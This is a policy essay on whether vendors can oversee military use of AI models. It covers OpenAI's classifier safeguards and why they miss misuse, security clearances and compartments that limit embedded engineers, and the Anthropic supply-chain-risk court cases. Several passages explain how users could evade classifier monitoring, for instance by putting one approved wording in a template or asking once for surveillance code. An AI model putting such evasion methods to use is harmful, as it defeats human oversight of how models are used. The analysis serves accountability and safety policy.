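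His answer doesn't prove that nobody at Anthropic knew. A cleared engineer at a headquarters might have known but not been allowed to tell him. But if he was being candid, no arrangement for monitoring the use of Claude had given Anthropic's chief executive the most basic fact about the deadliest known incident that might have involved it.

It is less clear how Anthropic learned that Claude was used in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the memorandum that justified the supply-chain risk designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He later explained in a declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies operational support software to the Pentagon. Press accounts have linked the complaint to the Maduro raid and the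 company to Palantir, but the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentions neither the raid nor Palantir.

The court could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. The order also doesn't explain why the executive thought Claude was involved. If the executive was trying to find out what had happened, asking a contractor made sense, because Anthropic had no logs to check. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. The executive's comment still became one of the Pentagon's stated reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. Vendors that can't see how their models are used have to ask, and other vendors will have noticed what happened to Anthropic.

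### Would mass surveillance set off enough alarms?

If OpenAI's arrangement is as good as the company suggests, classifiers run on every request and cleared staff may read what they flag. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who was writing for himself, not the company, argued in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, on the blog Windows on Theory, that such safeguards can work without being very accurate. No safety stack is perfect, he wrote, but it doesn't have to be, "given the 'mass' nature of mass surveillance". Someone who wants to watch a whole population must send a great many requests, and the classifiers will flag a few of them.

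The arithmetic behind this is sound. If each improper request independently has a chance *d* of raising a flag, then *n* such requests will raise at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a classifier catches only 1% of improper requests, ten of them have about a 10% chance of raising at least one flag, and a thousand are practically certain to.

Somebody then has to read the flags and pick out the real misuse from the false alarms. The following figures are invented. Users send 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are misuse. The classifier flags half of the misuse and 0.1% of the innocent requests, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag. The second column changes only the amount of misuse, to ten requests a day.

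| Per day | 1,000 misuse requests | 10 misuse requests |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 500 | 5 |
| False flags | 999 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are true | 33% | 0.5% |
| Time to review all flags | 125 hours | 84 hours |

In the first column, Barak's argument holds up well. Sixteen reviewers working eight-hour days could read every flag, and one in three would be real. Even a single engineer who read 50 flags picked at random would find about 17 real ones. In the second column, only about one flag in 200 would be real, and reading them all would still take ten or eleven people because innocent requests produce nearly all the flags. An official who tracked a handful of journalists or a former husband would fall in the second column. Barak's argument was not meant to cover such a case, but OpenAI's wording against the deliberate tracking of Americans presumably does.

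Review time doesn't have to limit oversight, because a second model could read 1,500 flags in minutes. Barak points out that AI can scale up monitoring just as it scales up surveillance. The harder problem is that a request may contain no sign of misuse.

A flag is informative only if the classifier is more likely to flag misuse than an innocent request. In the example it is 500 times as likely (50% against 0.1%), so a flag raises the odds that a request is misuse from 1:999 to about 1:2. But suppose that analysts make 1,000 searches of phone locations a day, that ten of these target demonstrators, and that those ten are worded like the rest. No classifier can then flag them at a higher rate than the others. If it flags half of all the searches, about five of the 500 flags will be misuse. That is 1%, the same share as among all the searches. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, and neither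 would having a person review the same text more carefully.

Readers of Barak's post raised a similar objection. One was more worried about surveillance that looks like ordinary data analysis than about users tricking the safeguards. This reader accepted that large-scale patterns of use might reveal such surveillance, but thought OpenAI would be attempting that kind of detection for the first time on a classified network, and without retained data. Another argued that the Pentagon might be free to word its requests to get around the safeguards unless the contract forbids it, and that it would be unlikely to tell the embedded engineers.

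Barak replied that OpenAI faces similar problems in guarding against biological and cyber attacks, where legitimate and malicious requests can be hard to tell apart. He added that mass surveillance would require a user to repeat a successful trick on a large scale without detection. That argument is reasonable for a user who improvises, but weaker for an institution that finds one acceptable wording and puts it in a template. The chances of detection are then no longer independent, because a classifier that misses the template once will miss it every time. Barak also conceded that the work of intelligence agencies might be harder to sort, and was glad that OpenAI was not starting with them.

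His premise that mass surveillance takes many requests also fits some methods better than others. Barak mentions research in which language models identified who wrote anonymous texts. Doing that to a city means having a model read something by every resident, so the number of requests grows with the population. With location data, an analyst can ask the model once for a program that finds where each phone is kept overnight, then run that program on ten phones or a million. In either case, the model's log shows one request for a few lines of code.

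Looking for patterns across many requests seems the most promising way to save Barak's argument. One search near a street corner means little, but 40,000 searches for home addresses in a single American city within a week would be hard to explain as protecting a base. To notice that pattern, someone must keep requests for weeks and link them across users and platforms. A vendor that holds only risk scores, or nothing, cannot do this. The Pentagon probably could, which helps against a rogue user but not against misuse ordered from the top.

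### What the text of a request leaves out

The two searches in the invented case look alike because most of the facts that distinguish them are not in the request. Some of those facts concern legal authority. Tracking one American's movements may be lawful only with a warrant, and the warrant is in a case file that nobody has a reason to paste into a prompt. An agency's lawyers may also have approved a whole programme months earlier, in a memo the analyst has never read.

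The source of the data also matters, and is often just as invisible. An agency can buy phone locations from a broker, obtain them with a court order or intercept them, and different rules apply to each method. The table that reaches the model may have the same three columns in every case. A classifier can infer a little from the table, such as whether the coordinates put the corner in Texas or Bahrain. But Texas has military bases too, and a search for people scouting their gates would also turn up Americans.

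OpenAI's wording prohibits intentional surveillance and deliberate tracking, so whether a search breaks that limit depends on what the analyst and her superiors meant to do. Whether a use breaks the limits on weapons depends on what happens after the model has answered. The model's log will be the same whether an officer studies a list of proposed targets for an hour or approves it in four seconds.

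Barak himself describes this blindness, using the example of a tax agency staffed by AI. Each model might behave perfectly well and still be unable to detect that its superiors had political reasons for choosing the person it was told to audit. A human official "goes home, reads the news" and can work out what is going on, whereas a language model starts each task afresh.

An embedded engineer could add context that a classifier lacks. She may remember that a demonstration passed that corner on Saturday. She eats lunch with the analysts and may notice that their section has suddenly taken an interest in an American city. If she could also read the requests, she might connect that interest to the demonstration, which neither the software nor a reviewer in another building would be likely to do. She would then have grounds for suspicion, but the analyst may have been trying to find out who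 made a credible threat against the marchers. To learn which it was, she would have to ask what the search was for, and then either take the analyst's word or see the case file, which secrecy rules may bar her from opening.

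## What do clearances and compartments let staff know, and tell their employer?

The engineer's clearance alone does not allow her to read the analyst's case file. Someone must also decide that she needs to know what is in it. Anyone she might want to tell, including her manager, the company's lawyers and its chief executive, must have both a clearance and a need to know.

### How an engineer gets a clearance

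Companies that handle American classified information must follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). Before any employee can see that information, the company itself needs a facility clearance. Under the manual's section on companies, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company can't apply for a clearance itself and must be sponsored by a government office that needs its work or a firm that already has a clearance. The company must also be organised under American law, have a record of lawful conduct, keep foreign influence within limits and pose no "unacceptable risk to national security interests". For Pentagon contracts, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) judges whether the company meets these requirements.

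The company can then request a clearance for an engineer who needs access for work under a classified contract. She fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check her background, and adjudicators at the agency decide. She must be a US citizen, with rare exceptions that never extend to top secret or intelligence information. This rules out some safety researchers at companies that recruit worldwide.

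Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), since amended, she must also consent to investigators seeing her financial, credit and foreign travel records in certain circumstances, for as long as she has access and for three years afterwards. Finally, she signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government, so OpenAI cannot release her from it, and it still binds her if she resigns.

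A company employee's first top secret clearance takes 243 days on average, according to the latest DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A secret clearance takes 197 days. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) has a lower figure, 60 days for the group of cases that includes top secret, but this covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. At the average pace, an engineer whose case began on 27 February, the day OpenAI reached its agreement, would have received a top secret clearance in late October.

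A company can get cleared staff quickly by hiring people who already have clearances, since the Pentagon takes about two days to accept someone it has vetted for another of its organisations. Former officials and defence contractors would know what normal military work looks like, which would help them recognise misuse, but they might also share the outlook of the people they oversee.

### Who decides what she needs to know

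The executive order defines need-to-know as a finding that someone requires specific information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". The finding comes from "an authorized holder" of the information, meaning someone who already has it properly.

In the invented case, that could be the analyst or the head of her section. The 1995 order makes each of them responsible for checking that the engineer needs the case file before letting her see it, and for challenging requests that don't seem well founded. The office she oversees can therefore control much of what she sees, and its members can refuse her in good faith. If her job is to keep the model connected to the unit's files, she can do it without knowing why the analyst wanted these phones, and an honest section head would have to tell her that she doesn't need the case file.

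She could answer that checking the search is part of her job, but she would need a basis for that in the contract. If the redacted System Oversight section of OpenAI's contract requires the company's staff to verify the limits on use, she could argue that verification is an authorised function and that she can't perform it without knowing the reasons for a search. The support role in the released text gives her a much weaker argument.

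Under the same rule, an engineer who has properly learned something at the secret or top secret level becomes an authorised holder herself. She can then judge whether a cleared colleague at OpenAI needs to know it, within the manual's limits on sharing inside a company. The section head has no general veto over her sharing it.

### What changes inside a compartment

Individual holders lose this discretion when information is in a compartment. The Pentagon uses two main kinds of compartment. Sensitive compartmented information concerns intelligence sources and methods. A special access programme protects something else that officials consider exceptionally sensitive, such as a new weapon or a planned operation. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows only a few senior officials, including the defense secretary, to create these programmes, and only when the ordinary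 rules would not protect the information enough.

The head of the agency that created such a programme sets the procedures for access, but the intelligence director sets them for intelligence programmes. Under the manual, the government authority in charge of the compartment decides whether company employees get access. In a Pentagon programme, someone usually nominates the candidate and explains what they would contribute. If the official responsible for access agrees, the programme's staff brief the new member, who signs a further secrecy agreement. Insiders call this being "read in".

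Nobody has to nominate the engineer for access to a programme, however high her clearance. The Pentagon keeps the existence of some programmes secret, so she may not know to ask for access. A programme's managers could also sincerely conclude that an outsider who wants to check their work contributes nothing to it.

Access can also be slow for innocent reasons. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), a representative of cleared companies complained that inefficiencies in nominating their staff for sensitive compartmented information had persisted for over a year. A Pentagon official pointed to an Air Force pilot that had cut processing times by 60 to 80 per cent. ClearanceJobs reported that an open query from the automated checks on cleared people can also halt a move to a new special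 access programme. An engineer waiting for access to a compartment therefore can't easily tell whether someone is keeping her out on purpose.

### Taking a concern up to the company

Suppose she has seen enough of the search for protesters' phones to worry about it. She can't call her employer in San Francisco from her own phone. The manual's section on secrecy, *Safeguarding classified information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids discussing classified information on unsecured lines or in public places. She needs to meet a cleared person in a suitable room. Not every cleared company has somewhere to store classified material, and companies complained at the March 2026 meeting that the government was taking 12 to 18 months to accredit facilities.

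The embedded employee also needs someone to tell who is allowed to know what she has seen. A company may share classified information with cleared employees who need it for work "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract". The manager who supervises her work probably qualifies. The executive who negotiated the red lines might not qualify, even with a clearance, unless enforcing them is also work under the contract.

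The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* requires clearances for the senior management official, the facility security officer, and the official who runs the programme against insider threats, meaning harm by people who already have access. The senior management official must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and cannot delegate accountability for them. This official is the most promising person for the engineer to approach, but the duty to stay informed comes from rules about protecting secrets and does not by itself give the official access to a compartment. In a large company, the official might also run only a subsidiary that does government work and have no power over the company's other decisions.

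The government decides whether other directors and senior officers need clearances. It may instead let the board formally exclude them from access to classified information. The board then declares that each person will neither need nor have that access, and holds no position from which they could "adversely affect" the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts.

That declaration is awkward for a company with red lines, because an executive who can cancel a Pentagon contract over a breach can affect how the company performs it. If the board excludes that executive, it tells the government in writing that the person who can act on a breach will not interfere. If the executive is cleared instead, the engineer can report a concern to them, unless it falls within a compartment the executive is not in. OpenAI's announcement mentions cleared engineers and researchers but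 no cleared executives.

| Person at the company | Need for a clearance | When the engineer could share a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management official, security officer, insider threat official | Required | When they need it for work under the contract |
| Other senior officers and directors | The government decides, and may allow exclusion | As above if cleared, never if excluded |
| Company's own lawyer | Not automatic | As above if cleared |
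| Executive of a parent company | The government vets parent and subsidiary separately | Only if both companies and the executive have clearances, and the contract work requires it |
| Outside lawyer hired for a lawsuit | Not automatic | Only if the agency that controls the secret authorises it |

For anything in a compartment, the listener must also have been admitted to it.

A cleared lawyer on the company's staff would be especially useful, because she could compare the search with the contract and the law and tell the engineer whether the concern is sound before anyone confronts the Pentagon. If the dispute reached court, the company would need the agency's permission to share the secret with litigators hired for the case. It could give the secret to the court only on instructions from the agency or the government's lawyer. So if OpenAI accused the Pentagon of a breach, the Pentagon would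 have considerable control over whether OpenAI's lawyers could learn the facts.

A committee of cleared directors could bring a concern closer to people with power over the contract. Companies under certain agreements to limit foreign influence already have one, called a government security committee. Its members include cleared directors with no previous involvement in the company, and they must ensure that violations of the company's security policies are promptly investigated and reported. An AI company could have a similar committee hear concerns about how the government uses its model.

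But the existing committees protect the government's secrets from the company's owners, so a committee that checked the government would need a new mandate. The company couldn't obtain clearances for the committee's members just in case a complaint arose, because the manual limits clearance requests to the minimum number of people a company needs and forbids it to build up "a cache of cleared employees". The government would have to accept hearing complaints as a reason for access.

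It might also object to the people chosen. Former intelligence chiefs would be natural members, but the Information Security Oversight Office records a complaint about executive orders that removed clearances from former senior intelligence officials on company boards. Industry had received no formal guidance about this since January 2025. Industry representatives also said that a policy on clearances for key managers had been stuck for more than three years. At the same meeting, an intelligence official reported that a policy on "overhead billets", positions that a company doesn't charge to a particular contract, was close to being signed. Depending on its terms, that policy might make it easier to clear executives and lawyers.

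If nobody above the engineer has the right access, she can only tell them that something troubles her and that someone with clearance should look into it. Her manager then can't judge whether she has found a crime or misunderstood a routine search. To find out, the company must ask the Pentagon for access, which alerts the people she is worried about. Asking also risks the kind of reaction Anthropic faced after an executive's comment to a contractor about the use of Claude.

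The company can't get around this by going public, because it may not publish classified information. It generally needs the government's approval before publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract, apart from basics such as the contract's general subject and total value. Boaz Barak acknowledged on Windows on Theory that secrecy makes abuse much harder to detect. He wanted OpenAI to be open about its process even where it could not report everything. Outsiders could then judge how the company handles complaints, but they still would not learn about the search.

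### How she can lose access

The most obvious threat to an engineer who complains is losing her clearance, but company employees have fairly good protection against that. When the government revokes someone's eligibility, the 1995 order entitles that person to a written explanation, the documents behind it as far as secrecy allows, a chance to reply with a lawyer's help, and an appeal. Company employees can also get a hearing at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a Pentagon body whose judges hear clearance disputes.

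Its lawyers also review the government's written reasons for denying or revoking company employees' clearances. In the year before the March 2026 meeting, they reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90, or about 9 per cent, for factual or legal errors. The office's director said that company employees had received these protections for 65 years and that the Pentagon was trying to extend them to its own staff. The review does catch errors, but there are no figures on how often it has helped someone who had accused the government of wrongdoing.

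The appeal process has gaps. When the government suspends an engineer's clearance, her company must cut off her access immediately, so she can't be on site while she argues her case. If she has a temporary clearance, which the agency can grant before finishing its checks, she can't appeal its withdrawal. An agency head can also withhold parts of the procedure by certifying that they would damage national security.

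The Pentagon can remove her more easily by deciding that she no longer needs access. Under the order, that decision is discretionary and "shall be conclusive", with none of the review that follows a revocation. The section head might tell OpenAI that the connection now works well and that the unit can manage without an engineer. She would keep her clearance, salary and reputation, but she would no longer see any searches.

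If she lost her clearance and went to court, she would face the precedent set by *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem, then dismissed him because the job required one. He appealed to the board that reviews federal dismissals. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the proper steps but could not review the substance of the clearance decision. The majority held that predicting whether someone might compromise secrets was a judgement for the executive branch, unless Congress specifically provided otherwise.

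Judges have generally applied the same restraint to their own review. They may still ask whether an agency followed its own rules, and the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims in another case that year. But if the engineer argued that the agency called her untrustworthy because she had complained, a judge would have to decide whether the agency's security concern was genuine, which is very close to the question that *Egan* leaves to the executive. Congress has since created separate protections against reprisals, with limits of their own. Neither the courts nor these protections would help her much if the section head had simply stopped needing her.

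The company depends on the government's judgement as well. If DCSA invalidates its facility clearance, the company can't bid for new classified contracts and may continue existing ones only if the customer agrees. The formal grounds for invalidation relate to security, not to complaints about misuse. Still, managers who hear an engineer's concern know that the government can decide whether their company remains eligible for classified work.

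### Can officials classify a search to hide it?

The 2009 order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. *Executive Order 12356* (1982) already contained this rule. On paper, it covers officials who put the search for protesters in a compartment because they know it is illegal.

The ban is hard to enforce, mainly because it depends on why officials classified the information. The agency's lawyers concluded in a memorandum that the search was lawful, so its leaders can say there is no violation to conceal. They can also point to an ordinary reason for secrecy, such as protecting a source or hiding what the military can do with phone data. In disputes over government records, courts have accepted that a document about unlawful conduct can still be properly classified. The ban is even harder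 to apply to breaches of contract. If a search is legal but exceeds OpenAI's limits, the officials who hide it are not concealing a violation of law, though they might be avoiding embarrassment.

An authorised holder who thinks a classification is improper may challenge it, first within the agency and then before an interagency panel. The order forbids retribution for this, and officials who knowingly misclassify information can face discipline or dismissal. But the order gives the engineer no right that she could enforce in court, and she must treat the information as secret while the challenge continues. The ban on improper classification therefore doesn't allow her to tell an uncleared manager, but she can cite it to people who already have access, or to the inspectors general and members of Congress who have lawful ways to receive such complaints.

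### Writing access into the programme

A company's employees can know what the government is doing despite secrecy rules. *Industrial Security* (2026), an April report by GAO, Congress's audit office, reports more than 12,500 cleared contractor facilities. The government's continuous checks on cleared people cover about 984,000 enrolments from industry. Contractors design secret aircraft, maintain intelligence systems and work inside compartments alongside officials every day, and the government accepts the risk because it needs their work.

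It could accept the same risk for oversight. A classified contract comes with a security specification, which sets out what access the work requires. The Pentagon and OpenAI could agree there, before any misuse, that certain people would be read into every compartment where officials used the model. These could include an engineer, a lawyer and an executive with the power to act. Refusing one of them access would then breach a written requirement. The 1995 order would help a little, since someone already in one special access programme should not normally be refused eligibility for another of the same sensitivity if they need the access. SWIFT offers a precedent outside AI, as its cleared representatives watched the US Treasury search the company's banking data.

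Managers of a secret programme have much less reason to admit an overseer than to admit an ordinary contractor. They give an aircraft engineer access because they want the aircraft to fly, but an overseer might object to what they do. This is a strong argument for settling overseers' access in advance, while the government still wants the company's signature, instead of leaving each section head to decide whether an overseer needs to know.

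Even a carefully written clause would leave two difficulties. Officials could still end a named person's access by deciding that she no longer needed it, so OpenAI would also need the right to send a replacement. And if officials used the model in a programme they kept secret from the company, it wouldn't know to send anyone.

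## Can they stop a use, and should a company be able to?

Suppose the engineer has seen the search and understands that it targets protesters' phones. She has the authority to speak to the analyst or stop helping, but any stronger step needs someone at her company, at the Pentagon, or both. The table lists the ways to stop a use, from mildest to strongest. The speeds are estimates based on how such systems usually work, since neither the companies nor the Pentagon has published any.

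| Means | Who must agree | How fast it works | What is known to be permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it with the user | Nobody, if both may discuss the work | Minutes | Nothing public forbids it |
| Decline to help | The engineer, then her employer if the customer complains | At once, until someone else helps | Unknown. OpenAI's released contract text assigns engineers to help users |
| Change a classifier | Whoever runs the safeguards | Hours or days | OpenAI claims full discretion. Google reportedly adjusts settings at the government's request |
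| Suspend an account | Whoever controls the accounts, often the agency or the platform's maker | Minutes after they agree | Unknown |
| Withdraw the model | Whoever controls the machines | Minutes if the vendor runs the service. Otherwise, whenever the host removes it | Unknown for OpenAI. Anthropic had no means of doing it |
| End the contract | The company's executives, and perhaps a court if the Pentagon denies the breach | Weeks or months | OpenAI says it could after a breach |

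Talking to the analyst may do more good than it seems, because she may never have read OpenAI's contract, and people who cross a limit by mistake will often stop when a colleague points it out. If she is acting on orders, she will answer that the agency's lawyers have approved the search. If the engineer then refuses to help, that delays the unit only a little, until the section head asks OpenAI for a more cooperative engineer.

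If OpenAI is right that it has full discretion, a classifier is the strongest tool it could use without asking anyone. But the search for protesters reads just like the search for people scouting a base, so OpenAI could not block one without blocking the other, and many of the complaints would come from units doing legitimate work.

Suspending one user is more precise, but a vendor may be unable to do it. When analysts reach a model through a platform such as Maven, the vendor may see only the platform's account, and closing that account would cut off everyone on the platform. The agency could block a single analyst, and would if she were using the model to find her former husband, but it would have no reason to block her for running a search its leaders had ordered.

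Withdrawing a model is even harder on a closed network, where Anthropic could not shut Claude down. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement to change the model, whereas firms can update ordinary software piece by piece. The only technical step it could take was to withhold the next version, which might take months to have an effect. OpenAI says it runs its own service, so it could presumably stop answering requests within minutes. But that would also cut off every other unit relying on the model, perhaps during a rescue, and it is hard to imagine an executive doing that over one search.

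### Ending the contract for a breach

OpenAI says that it could terminate the agreement if the government breaks the terms, "as with any contract", but that it doesn't expect to need to.

The federal government normally reserves the right to end a contract whenever it likes, and the supplier has no matching right. A standard clause in ordinary procurement contracts also requires the supplier to keep working during a dispute over a claim. OpenAI's deal may give the company better terms, because it grew out of a prototype agreement, which can depart from the standard clauses. The clauses OpenAI has published don't cover termination.

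OpenAI would also have to show that the Pentagon had breached the contract. If the signed contract contains the wording announced on 2 March, deliberately tracking Americans would be a breach even where the law allowed it. For many other uses the only limit is "all lawful purposes", so OpenAI would have to show that the Pentagon had acted illegally.

Under that phrase, a court could find that the Pentagon's lawyers were wrong about whether a use is lawful. In practice, their reading governs until somebody overturns it, and few people are in a position to try. The protesters don't know that anyone has tracked their phones, and in 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications. OpenAI might know about the search, but would need the Pentagon's permission to show the evidence to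 its outside lawyers. The Intercept wrote that the deal ultimately allows any use the government deems legal. That goes a little further than the published text, which has some limits of its own, but it is probably close to how the deal would work.

OpenAI's reassurance on surveillance has a similar weakness. OpenAI says the Pentagon made clear that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. The Pentagon's lawyers could later decide that it is legal, or they could still consider it illegal but conclude that a search around one street corner is not "mass" surveillance.

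### What happened when Anthropic held to its limits

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence of what a company risks by holding to its limits, although Anthropic was refusing to sign new terms, not enforcing a clause already signed. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept its two red lines, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

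Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might force it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defence requires. The court later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

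Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work. Both men also expected the company to keep working during a six-month phase-out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. Anthropic therefore couldn't have ended the military's use of Claude at once, even after the government dismissed it.

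The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge it in different courts because one of the laws, passed in 2018, sends disputes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
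| Risk covered | That an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, for example to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: set aside | 25 September 2026: upheld, 2 to 1 |

### The California ruling

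Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of the law Hegseth had cited, and that his ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went beyond what that law authorised.

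Much of Lin's reasoning relied on timing. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company for top secret work and praised its product. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found the email hard to reconcile with the memorandum in which Michael had just called the company hostile.

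The government also argued that it could not rule out hidden tampering. Its lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would other products, according to Fortune (2026). This worry is serious, but it applies to every vendor. Lin noted that the government had conceded this, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. She also stressed that the Pentagon was still free to buy from another vendor.

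### The appeals ruling

On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation of Anthropic while the case went on. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes their opinion in detail. Under the 2018 law, "any person" may pose a risk by manipulating a product so as to deny its function. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the judges' readings of these words in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026): to manipulate is to arrange or control something skilfully, and to deny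 is to decline to allow it. Read this way, neither word requires ill will. Anthropic controls what Claude will do and had declined to allow two uses. The judges had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that wants current models has to keep accepting new versions, and the company that trains them can decide what they refuse. In effect, the majority accepted that a company's ordinary influence over its own model can be a security risk when the company is willing to use that influence against the customer's wishes.

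They also declined to require a less severe response. Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. If the Pentagon had been wrong to skip advance notice, the error was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and lost. Another company in the same position could therefore be penalized before it had a chance to object.

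Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberate, deceptive subversion. So, on her reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Bot Mutiny reports that she also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to give Hegseth what he wanted or risk the same label.

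The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law, which has a narrower definition. But the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for public criticism. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's finding that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. For a company considering whether to enforce a limit, the danger lies in taking the dispute to the public if Lin is right, but even a quiet refusal is enough to bring on the designation if the majority is right.

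On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that what Congress said when it made the law also points to a narrower meaning. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No later ruling is known. Until one comes, the first designation is void and the second keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

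### How much a threat to leave is worth

A threat to withdraw can restrain the Pentagon only if officials would mind the withdrawal and believe the company would go through with it. Anthropic's case gives them reasons to doubt that a company would. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The revenue figures were forecasts by a company that was suing, and Lin's orders prevented some of the damage. But an executive at another company will have those figures in mind when deciding whether one suspicious search justifies a confrontation.

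OpenAI could be more exposed than Anthropic was, because it claims much more direct control over its safeguards than Anthropic had over a running model. If OpenAI used that control to block something the Pentagon considered lawful and essential, the majority's definition would seem to apply. It would look odd for the Pentagon to call an arrangement a security risk after signing it, but the Pentagon also accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years before objecting to them.

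The Pentagon, meanwhile, has become less dependent on any one company. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of any dispute with its maker. Replacing Claude took more than six months, though the work inside Maven moved well before the rest. With several companies' models already installed, the next replacement should be much quicker, and an analyst whose request OpenAI blocks may only have to pick another model from a menu.

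When users can switch so easily, the most permissive supplier whose model is good enough for the job sets the practical limit. On the reported terms, that may be xAI. If the Pentagon already has the files of an open-weight model, nobody outside can withdraw it. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. If all of them had accepted those terms and enforced them in the same way, the Pentagon would have gained nothing by switching. But no company had to accept them, and Google's reported terms give it less control than OpenAI has.

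A supplier still has some leverage if its model is better than any rival's, but only until a competitor catches up. After the designation, federal agencies discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for cyber defence, and news reports cited by the court said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

Anthropic's refusal may also have helped change the terms for OpenAI, which took its place. The refusal was public, people reacted, and within days OpenAI announced tighter wording on surveillance. An embedded engineer's discovery could hardly have that effect, since she and her employer would have to keep it secret.

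### The case for leaving it to the government

Some critics think companies should not be able to stop a use, even if they could do so reliably. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He also accused the company of wanting a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line.

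Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but his alarm is understandable, because a commander who has to call Anthropic during an attack needs a private company's permission to act. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. Even so, a rule that the company can waive case by case gives it more power over particular operations than a rule with no exceptions.

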